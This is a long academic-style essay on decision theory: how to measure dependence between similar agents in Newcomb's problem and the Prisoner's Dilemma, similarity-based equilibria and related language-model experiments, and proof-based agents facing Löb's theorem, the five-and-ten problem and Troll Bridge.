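It is easy to check whether two programs have the same code, and game theorists have applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each submit a program to play the game, and each program can read the other. One possible program is "cooperate if the opponent's program is equal to this one, and otherwise defect". If both players submit it, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) traces this program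 to a 1984 paper by McAfee. However, the program defects against a copy of itself with a renamed variable or an extra space.

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of computing the same function, which ignores such accidents. But no general method can check whether two programs compute the same function. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on the function a program computes, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same function as the agent is one such property.

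No program can decide in every case whether another program computes the same function as the agent's program, A. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect test for computing the same function as A. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, throws away the result, and then does whatever A does. The new program gives the same outputs as A if M stops, and no outputs if M never stops. We could therefore use the test to decide whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's proof.

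Despite Rice's theorem, we can sometimes prove that two particular programs are equivalent. If someone has translated a program into another language line by line, the match may be easy to find. But someone who wants to hide a copy can make it as hard to recognise as they like. Suppose an opponent reads the serial number n of each game and checks whether the nth even number after 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is, the opponent does what the agent would do, and otherwise it does the opposite. This opponent matches the agent in every game if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. An agent therefore cannot always recognise its own algorithm in disguise, which answers a question Soares and Fallenstein asked.

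A match in the current game doesn't show that the opponent's choice depends on the agent's, even though the agent can check for such a match with any ordinary serial number. A program that consists of the single instruction "return C" gives the same output as an agent that cooperates, but it would still return C if the agent's algorithm returned D. Requiring a match on every input makes such coincidences less likely, but it is stricter than we want. Two programs that treat every game alike and differ only on one chess puzzle compute different functions, and it would be odd if this made their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma independent.

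### Which function does a physical system compute?

Predictors, people and calculators are physical systems, so before comparing their functions we must say which functions they compute. Shagrir (2022) begins *The Nature of Physical Computation* by asking what it means to say that a physical system computes, and why we describe laptops and nervous systems this way but seldom stomachs, hurricanes or rocks. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is no objective answer to which function a physical system computes, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice.

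MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator may compute the answer and then return its negative. Or people in the foreign land may use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case both calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill holds that there is no fact, beyond the physical processes, about which function each calculator is "really" computing. The same would then be true of a predictor's simulation of an agent. If we read its symbols one way, it runs the agent's algorithm and the agent should take one box, but on another reading it runs a different algorithm and the agent should take both.

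One commenter on the essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate one's outputs into the other's without losing anything that matters. If an agent outputs "two-box" and its simulation outputs the same thing in French, the agent only has to ask whether it prefers that both take two boxes or that both take one. This seems to answer the example. If 2 + 2 had come to 5, the ordinary calculator would have shown 5 and the foreign one −5, whatever anyone takes the sign to mean. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know whether the predictor would have filled the box, which does not depend on how we label the simulation's output.

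MacAskill also has a second, harder argument. Most accounts of physical computation say that a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be paired with the algorithm's states. If we can choose any pairing, a great many systems run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. An agent that imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to its choice. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, agreed that this is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account must avoid this result.

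One natural restriction is that the pairing must hold for inputs the system did not receive as well as for those it did. A stretch of economic history that happens to match one run of an algorithm would usually fail this test, because the economy would not have followed the algorithm on a different input. The restriction uses only ordinary counterfactuals about physical events. It should exclude most accidental matches, but it doesn't guarantee that each system computes exactly one function.

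Demski also replied that he has other reasons to need facts about what a physical system computes. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations occur in it, and that anyone who denies such facts has to give up the view that minds are computations. This is a good reply to people who hold that view, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept FDT. Demski suggested that logical counterfactuals might be partly subjective, like the probabilities a person brings to a decision. He granted that adding more indeterminacy to decision theory makes it worse, even if it already has some.

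### Sharp jumps in the advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT treats predictions very differently from mere statistical regularities, although there is no sharp line between them. Suppose a physical condition S, such as a brain lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to cause money to appear in box B. MacAskill expects an FDT agent to regard this as a statistical regularity and take both boxes. Now suppose S works through another person, who looks for S in the agent and puts the money in the box if she finds it. She is making a prediction, so MacAskill presumes the FDT agent will now take one box. We can then imagine a series of cases in which she understands less and less of what she is doing, or in which S itself changes by small steps into something like a predictor. FDT's advice has to switch somewhere in each series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical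 change could make this difference.

The commenter Vaniver disputed the first comparison. In the simplest graph, S is upstream of the agent's decision whether or not someone looks at S, so the agent's output does not affect the money and the agent takes both boxes either way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a similar case, in which the predictor looks only at eye colour. Vaniver's reply does not cover a series that ends with a full simulation of the agent, because the advice does change somewhere along that series.

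Several commenters pointed out that any rule for maximising something will produce sudden switches. For example, someone choosing between two similar hotels will switch when one becomes a penny more expensive than the other. Demski added that CDT's advice also changes abruptly when an agent's uncertainty about the causal structure shifts slightly.

The comparison with hotels is fair only if dependence comes in degrees. When the hotel prices cross, the two rooms cost almost the same, so a traveller who picks the wrong one loses a penny. If dependence were all or nothing, the values in Newcomb's problem would jump when the advice switched from two-boxing to one-boxing. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, one-boxing would go from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing to being worth $979,000 more. An agent that was slightly wrong about where the switch falls could lose $979,000 in expectation.

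Let w be the probability that the prediction follows the agent's output, and suppose that otherwise the box's chance of being full doesn't depend on what the agent does. Taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 × w on average and costs $1,000. The advice switches at w = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, so a small mistake about w costs very little. Defenders of FDT can therefore answer the objection about jumps if they accept degrees of dependence, but they need a way to determine the degree.

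Another of MacAskill's examples shows why the degree of similarity matters even when it is small. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might instead rely on the agent's past behaviour, or on having painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading of FDT the agent takes both boxes. MacAskill argues that most realistic predictions would be of this kind, so FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory. Several commenters were happy to take both boxes when the prediction is based on nationality, because the agent's choice doesn't change its nationality.

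Demski was less sure that there is no link at all. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why a Scottish agent takes two boxes. If the agent's reasoning had led it to take one box, those 10% might have taken one box too. Demski thought that this change might be too small to affect the prediction. By the calculation above, however, one-boxing is better if there is more than a one in 1,000 chance that the change would affect the prediction, so we can't ignore the link just because it is weak.

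### An opponent that mirrors the agent imperfectly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can calculate how strong the link has to be. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the graph they want, the agent's algorithm A() has arrows to both the agent's act and the opponent's act. A random variable that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's choice also has an arrow to the opponent's act. Both acts have arrows to the agent's payoff.

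Let p be the probability that the opponent mirrors the agent. With the payoffs used earlier, setting A() to C gives the agent 2 if the opponent mirrors it and 0 if the opponent does the opposite, for an average of 2p. Setting A() to D gives 1 if the opponent mirrors it and 3 if not, for an average of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better when 2p > 3 − 2p, that is, when p is above 3/4. In a footnote to their longer report, Soares and Fallenstein say that it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who mirrors the agent 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The graph leads to the same choice, since at p = 0.9 cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

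The answer depends on how the opponent behaves when it does not mirror the agent. Suppose it mirrors the agent with probability w, and otherwise cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2w + 2q(1 − w). Defecting is worth w × 1 + (1 − w)(2q + 1), which simplifies to 1 + 2q(1 − w). The q terms are the same in both, so cooperating is better when w is greater than 1/2.

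| What the opponent does when it does not mirror | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the agent's act | 2p | 3 − 2p | p > 3/4 |
| Cooperates with fixed probability q | 2w + 2q(1 − w) | 1 + 2q(1 − w) | w > 1/2 |

Both thresholds come from the same rule. Let x be the probability that the opponent would cooperate if the agent's output were C, and let y be the probability that it would cooperate if the agent's output were D. Cooperating is worth 2x and defecting is worth 1 + 2y, so the agent should cooperate when x − y is greater than 1/2. This difference is a natural measure of the dependence weight, which is how much the agent treats the opponent's output as varying with its own. If the opponent mirrors the agent with probability p and otherwise does the opposite, the weight is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which reaches 1/2 at p = 3/4. An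 opponent of this kind that mirrors the agent 80% of the time has a weight of 0.6. If the opponent mirrors the agent with probability w and otherwise acts independently, the weight is w.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues use a general version of the game in which mutual cooperation pays G, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets G + 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The payoffs above are the case G = 2. The same calculation shows that the agent should cooperate when the dependence weight is above 1/G. If mutual cooperation is worth 100 times as much as mutual defection, a weight of just over 1% is enough.

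An agent cannot work out any of these weights from how often two players' acts have matched alone. Suppose two players each defect in 90% of their games, independently of each other. Their acts match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but the dependence weight is 0. Against an independent opponent like this, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.2. If an opponent instead mirrors the agent 82% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting is worth 1.36. An agent that knew only the match rate could not tell which opponent it faced.

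A predictor's accuracy also doesn't show whether its prediction depends on the algorithm's output. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they predict by working through its code, their prediction may well depend on its output. But if the system cooperates in 90% of its games, a programmer who always guesses "cooperate" is just as accurate, and her guess does not depend on what the system does in this game.

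This ambiguity appears when language models reason about similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to consistent cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its samples, and never at the highest scores. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. The score did not determine what the other player would do otherwise, so these models had to make an assumption. Most often they assumed the other player would defect, which gives a threshold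 for cooperating of 50%, but in a few cases they assumed it would do the opposite of what they did, which gives 75%.

Kundu and colleagues formalized the first kind of reasoning. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their version, a player who considers a change assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b, and will otherwise keep the original strategy. If no player can gain by changing under this assumption, they call the result a b-similarity equilibrium. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If b is 1, everyone must use whichever common strategy is best for all of them.

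In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, the same threshold as for w. Above it, a player who considers switching from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than the 1 from staying. A player who considers switching from mutual cooperation to defection expects b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from staying. For games with n players, Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range of a player's payoffs. With b = 0.9, this bound is 10% of the range for two players and about 61% for ten. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no such equilibrium.

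The model can be used to work out what follows from a given weight, but not where the weight comes from. Kundu and colleagues offer the model mainly as a description of how language models behave. They accept that someone who follows CDT and regards b as a mere correlation will defect whatever the value of b.

### Why one number is not enough

Even a correct average weight may be wrong for the decision an agent faces. For example, a predictor might run a crude model of an agent in various Newcomb problems. The agent first applies a few simple rules and does a long calculation only if they give no answer. The predictor's model contains only the rules, and returns "two-box" whenever they give no answer. Suppose the rules give an answer in 80% of the problems. In those problems the model and the agent do the same computation, so one node can stand for both outputs and the dependence weight is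 1. In the other 20%, the model returns "two-box" whatever the long calculation yields, so the weight is 0.

An agent that used a weight of 0.8 throughout would be wrong about every problem, and the match rate would not show the error. If the long calculation takes account of how the predictor works, its result in the hard problems will be to take both boxes. The model will then be right every time, even though its output in the hard problems does not depend on the agent's. So the agent needs a separate weight for each input. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly give the agent's function a separate node for each observation.

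Dependence can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose an agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and a predictor's model computes only whether the number will be odd or even. If the model's answer had been different, the agent's number would have been different too. But if the agent's number had been different, the model's answer might have stayed the same. Changing 3 to 5 leaves the answer at "odd", while changing 3 to 4 makes it "even". To choose a number, the agent needs to know how the model's answer varies with the number it picks. A general similarity score for the agent and the model can't provide this, because the effect depends on which two numbers the agent is comparing.

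Another problem is that the weight depends on where in the algorithm we put the agent's node, how finely we divide the algorithm, and which version of the logical do-operator we use. In the example with the simple rules, we treated the result of the rules and the agent's output as one node. We could instead draw the rules as a separate node, with one arrow to the agent's final output and another to the predictor's model. If the agent sets its final output and cuts the arrows into it, the result of the rules stays the same, and so does the prediction. The weight falls from 1 to 0, although nothing about the agent or the predictor has changed. If the agent instead keeps the arrows and reasons back from its output to the rules, the prediction changes as well.

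In an exchange on Less Wrong, someone proposing his own decision theory asked whether anyone had written about how to weight the links between similar but non-identical entities. He accepted that an AI should cooperate with an opponent whose source code turned out to be identical, and that there is some logical connection if the opponent has a decent model of the agent. But he had seen no argument about how the strength of the connection varies with similarity, and he guessed that it is negligible between any two humans alive today in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A researcher who had worked on logical graphs replied that nobody had written about this. He called it the open part of the problem, since there was no good formalism for how changing one algorithm affects a related one.

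Neither of them gave an argument for the guess about humans, though it may be right. Many differences between two people have no bearing on a particular choice. If they learned the same argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma and both decide by thinking it through, the reasoning that settles their choice may be much the same. But they may also reach the same conclusion for quite different reasons, or decide by mood. With G = 2, the link must exceed 1/2 to justify cooperation, so it can be far from negligible and still be too weak. With G = 100, the claim that people should defect against each other requires a weight below 1%, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that without a way to measure it. One idea is to measure the link by how short a proof leads from one output to the other, but two people's reasoning is not in a form that allows this.

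### Letting the players see how similar they are

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by changing who makes the decision. In their model, two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are, and it chooses its act based on that number. The number might come from a mediator who wants to help the players cooperate, or the players might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. The policies learn nothing else about each other, unlike a program that reads its opponent's source code.

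For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues consider policies that cooperate if the number they see is at most some threshold, and otherwise defect. The difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds, and each policy sees this gap plus some random noise, which we can take to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each policy sees 1/4 plus noise. The first policy cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and the second cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

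If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers her threshold by a small amount e. Her policy receives e plus noise and compares it with 1 − e, so it defects with probability 2e. The opponent's policy also receives e plus noise but compares it with 1, so it defects with probability e. A player gains 1 by defecting and loses G if the opponent defects, so she gains 2e and loses G × e, which leaves her worse off if G is greater than 2. Raising her threshold doesn't help, because her policy already cooperates every time and the gap makes the opponent sometimes defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It remains one at G = 2, where a principal who lowers her threshold slightly neither gains nor loses.

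This fits the earlier rule that the agent should cooperate when the dependence weight is above 1/G. When a principal makes her policy defect a little more often, the opponent's policy defects more often by half that amount. This ratio of 1/2 plays the role of the dependence weight, and it is at least 1/G whenever G is at least 2. But here it is an ordinary causal effect. The principal's choice of policy changes the number that the other policy sees, which changes what that policy does. Someone who follows CDT can accept every step, and nobody has to ask what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. Oesterheld and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical issues that arise for the agent by taking the principals' point of view.

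Their main result is that an outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, which is the most a player can be sure of when the opponent is trying to keep that payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the opponent can defect and the player's best response is to defect too. In the proof, the two principals submit policies that play their parts in the desired outcome when the difference is 0, and otherwise punish the opponent as severely as possible. The measure is 0 if both have submitted exactly these policies, and 1 otherwise. A measure with only two possible values can therefore support every cooperative outcome that full access to source code can.

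A badly chosen measure can therefore also support unequal outcomes. With G = 2, one measure supports an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, with average payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively. This measure has to count the two different policies as perfectly similar and two copies of one of them as different, which conflicts with the ordinary meaning of similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require that the measure treat the players alike, that copies get the lowest difference scores, and that high scores reveal little about the opponent. They also limit the result to games, such as this one, in which the players have the same options and each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff. Under these conditions, if there is an equilibrium in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse, its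 payoffs are unique and equal for both players.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, in a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. When two networks just took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. The networks then settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Simple learning methods can therefore find such equilibria, although the networks lost much of their initial cooperation as they adapted to each other.

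All this depends on the players receiving a number that changes when their policies change, and Oesterheld and colleagues mostly take that number as given. Kundu and colleagues studied how to obtain it, and their experiments show how easily it can mislead. They told five models that the similarity score came from a particular set of questions, some about decision problems and others about everyday interests, personality or moral choices. The source made little difference to how often the models cooperated. In two conditions, the score supposedly measured how well the players' sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses agreed, which is no evidence about how either would play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that cooperates because of such a score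 can be exploited by an opponent that defects.

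## Can formal proofs tell us what follows from a different output?

Soares and Fallenstein treat the whole environment as one program, with no decision graph, which leads to a procedure they call proof-based updateless decision theory, or proof-based UDT. The agent asks what it can prove from the assumption that its algorithm returns an action a, rather than what would happen if its algorithm returned a. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the precise model to Vladimir Slepnev, who posted it on Less Wrong in 2011.

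### Searching for the best provable outcome

Let E() be a program that computes how the whole situation turns out, and let A() be the agent's program, which E() contains. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code the text of a program and the steps of its run as numbers, so PA can prove theorems about what programs return. Some of these have the form

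A() = a → E() = o,

where the arrow is the logician's plain "if ... then", which is true whenever its first half is false.

The procedure takes descriptions of E() and A(), a list of actions, and a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each action in order to see whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome, and returns the first action with such a proof. If no action has one, it moves on to the next outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first action on the list. No real computer could run this procedure, because no amount of searching can show that a proof does not exist. Soares and Fallenstein want only to define the best action, so they assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a proof exists.

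In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. E() runs A() once for each player and looks up the payoff. The procedure first looks for a proof that C leads to 3, then for a proof that D leads to 3, and finds neither. It then looks for a proof that C leads to 2. This is provable in PA from the code of E(), because if A() returns C, both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. The procedure therefore returns C.

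We still have to show that explosion does not produce a proof that C or D leads to 3. If PA could prove that A() does not return C, it would also prove, by explosion, that C leads to 3. The procedure would find this proof and return C, so PA would have proved something false, which we assume it never does. The same argument shows that PA cannot prove that A() does not return D.

The procedure doesn't have to find the agent's copies or draw arrows between them. If the opponent's program is written in a different programming language, a proof about E() will use the fact that the two programs match, provided PA can prove it. The procedure also handles the opponent that relies on Goldbach's conjecture, because each game involves only one even number, and PA can settle that case by trying a finite number of sums.

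Soares and Fallenstein developed the procedure in their conference paper, and their longer report applies it to a blackmailer who has stolen the agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, since a blackmailer who foresees payment releases the virus. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer's prediction comes from the same program and would also be "refuse", so the blackmailer would not release the virus. The agent therefore refuses. A CDT agent pays, because it treats a prediction based on stolen code as unaffected by its choice.

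The procedure works only where suitable proofs exist. If an opponent randomly mirrors the agent 80% of the time, no single payoff follows from either act. PA may also be too weak, especially when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

### Advice for a program that always returns Low

Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best action for an agent whose whole program is "return Low". The answer should be High. But PA can prove that the program does not return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure tries Med before High, it selects Med as the best action.

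Soares and Fallenstein, following Benson-Tilsen, show that this does not happen when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose PA proves that the procedure will not take some action a. By explosion, PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure starts with that outcome, so it returns either a or another action that provably leads to the same outcome. It cannot return a, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. So it returns the other action and actually gets the best outcome. If PA cannot rule out any action, then no conditional is provable merely because its first half is provably false. In both cases the agent gets the best outcome that it can provably get.

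This protects the agent's own decision, but it gives us no way to evaluate any other program's options. We might say that "return Low" has no choice to evaluate, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent. It is harder to say that a long program has no choice when it weighs its options, even if it also provably returns Low.

### Löb's theorem

The argument for self-evaluation depends on trying the best outcomes first. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 explains what can go wrong otherwise. Write □P for the sentence "PA proves P". This is itself a sentence about numbers, so PA can reason about it. Löb's theorem states:

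If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though we trust PA to prove only truths. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed by Gödel's methods, that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason within PA. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable. It is also provable that S is provable, because PA can check any proof that exists. Together these give a proof of P, and □P → P then gives P. We have shown that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. This proves S, so S is provable, and therefore P holds.

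### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a version of the problem in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The universe is a program U() that returns the amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs that taking $5 leads to x, that taking $10 leads to y, and that x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds them and the $10 otherwise.

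This agent takes the $5, even though it looks safe. To see why, let P be the sentence "If A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0."

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof that $5 leads to more than $10 does, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" has a false first half and is true.
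5. Both halves of P are therefore true. This shows that if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. PA can carry out this reasoning, since it only requires reading the code of two short programs. So PA proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

MIRI calls this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action leads to some outcome, which holds only because the agent does not take that action. The agent cannot correct itself by thinking longer, because it has made no mistake in logic. Its designer made the mistake of using a plain "if ... then" as a guide to what would happen.

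People can have equally strange thoughts about options they reject. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might predict that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she is right to reject the $5. The agent's absurd prediction, however, leads it to reject the better option, and that rejection makes the prediction true. Reasoners that use probabilities instead of proofs have a related problem.

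### Repairing the search

Part of the problem is that this agent treats the two bills differently, taking the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. We could instead have it look for any proof about each bill and take the bill with the better result. Its choice then depends on which proofs it finds first. If it looks at short proofs first, it soon finds that taking the $10 leads to 10, so it takes the $10. But MIRI points out that spurious proofs can also be short. If we replace U() with a program that provably gives the same results but is much harder to predict, the genuine proof becomes long. The spurious proof hardly grows, because it doesn't require working through U(), so the agent finds it first.

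Benson-Tilsen worked out which search orders are safe for a simple class of agents. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and stores the first payoff that has a proof. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. PA can also prove the true payoff of each action.

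For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it stores a false payoff, PA proves two different payoffs for that action, and so proves that the agent does not take it. By explosion, PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent stores the first one on its list.

Suppose the agent tests a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10, the agent would store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so would leave the $10. PA can prove this conditional about the agent's search, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent leaves the $10, and the agent gets $5.

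Suppose the agent tests 10 first for both bills, and ties go to the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent leaves the $10, the agent would store 10 for that bill and take it, so PA would have proved something false. PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that an agent that knows only which actions and payoffs are possible can guarantee the best result only by starting every list with something at least as good as every possible payoff. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure does this when it begins with the best outcome.

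Another repair, which Benson-Tilsen attributes to Vladimir Nesov, is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before it considers any payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If there is such a proof, the agent takes the action at once. As long as PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, because taking the action would make the theorem false.

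In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove that the $10 leads to 10 by reading U(). If PA could also prove that the $10 leads to 0, the two proofs together would prove that the agent leaves the $10, but the rule makes such a proof impossible. Only the genuine conditional is left, so the agent takes the $10. The rule also works when payoffs have no upper limit, so that there is no best one to test first. In that case, Benson-Tilsen starts each list with a symbol that ranks above every number, which has the same effect as the rule. His result is therefore that agents of this kind must play chicken, or do something equivalent, to be sure of the best payoff.

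He was not fully satisfied with this. The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The theorem covers only agents that can find out whether any given sentence is provable. Benson-Tilsen took its unappealing result as a reason to study agents that do not know all the consequences of their beliefs.

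### Troll Bridge

Both repairs stop PA from proving that the agent avoids an action that would have been better. Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where this is not enough. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10, and wading through the stream instead 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

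Consider a simple agent that crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to a payoff of 10, and otherwise takes the stream. Let Q be the sentence "If the agent crosses, the payoff is −10."

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10. So PA has proved this as well.
3. Crossing cannot lead to both −10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
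4. But the agent has crossed after a successful search, and PA can check this search step by step. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. This shows that if PA proves Q, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent concludes that crossing would lead to an explosion, and takes the stream. Adding the chicken rule does not help. With the rule, the agent also crosses if it finds a proof that it will not cross, but in that case PA is again inconsistent and the bridge explodes. The argument for Q therefore still holds.

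Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it seems that the bridge would probably have held. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He does not criticise it for staying off the bridge. It acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

An earlier post with the same example, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, locates the error in the inference from the act to the proof search that caused it. Yudkowsky's agent with seven possible actions made the same mistake. In a causal graph, the do-operator would cut the connection between the search and the act. But a plain "if ... then" has no arrows to cut, so anything the act implies about the agent's reasons counts as a consequence of the act.

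The post mainly criticizes a suggestion by Garrabrant. Roughly, if a short proof shows that an act leads to one result, and only much longer proofs show that it leads to another, the short proof should give the genuine counterfactual. Suppose the agent at the bridge can search only proofs up to some length. PA can still prove quite briefly that crossing leads to disaster. It can also prove that crossing leads to 10, by running the agent and finding that it does not cross, but any such proof must exceed the agent's limit. The suggestion therefore selects disaster, which is the wrong consequence.

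The mistake is more serious in a version with probabilities. Here the agent has a probability for each of its own acts, gives probability 1 to anything it can prove, and normally takes the act with the higher expected payoff. To avoid dividing by zero, it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. By a similar use of Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it refuses to cross. It would give up a payoff of 10 even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. An agent that can weigh risks should cross unless it thinks its logic is very likely to be faulty, but this one doesn't weigh them because it treats the proof as certain. Demski reports that a learning agent can cross safely many times and then stop for good when it discovers the proof.

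One reader of the post objected that the agent's reasoning was sane: if it crosses, it must have proved that its own logic is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski agreed that the reasoning is not obviously wrong for an agent that needs proof before it acts, but he found it circular. He compared it to a chess player who sees a winning queen sacrifice but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players give up their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves. In the discussion, he conceded that a strange move can be a reasonable sign of later mistakes, but he said this makes no sense if the player's only reason for calling the move bad is that she expects those mistakes. He thought the version with probabilities was clearly circular in this way, since its agent has no separate reason to think crossing is dumb.

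Another reader said that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent itself should consider only the effects of crossing. This seems right, but it requires an account of which logical facts count as effects of an act, and proofs have not provided one.

Another objection is that a troll can defeat any decision theory if we are free to choose what counts as a dumb reason. Demski answered that the theory's own supporters would have to accept the definition. This is a fair condition, and the example meets it, because someone who thinks agents should act on proofs can hardly defend acting on proofs from an inconsistent system. Others complained that the result depends on what the agent does by default, and Demski replied that the troll's rule can be changed to fit the default.

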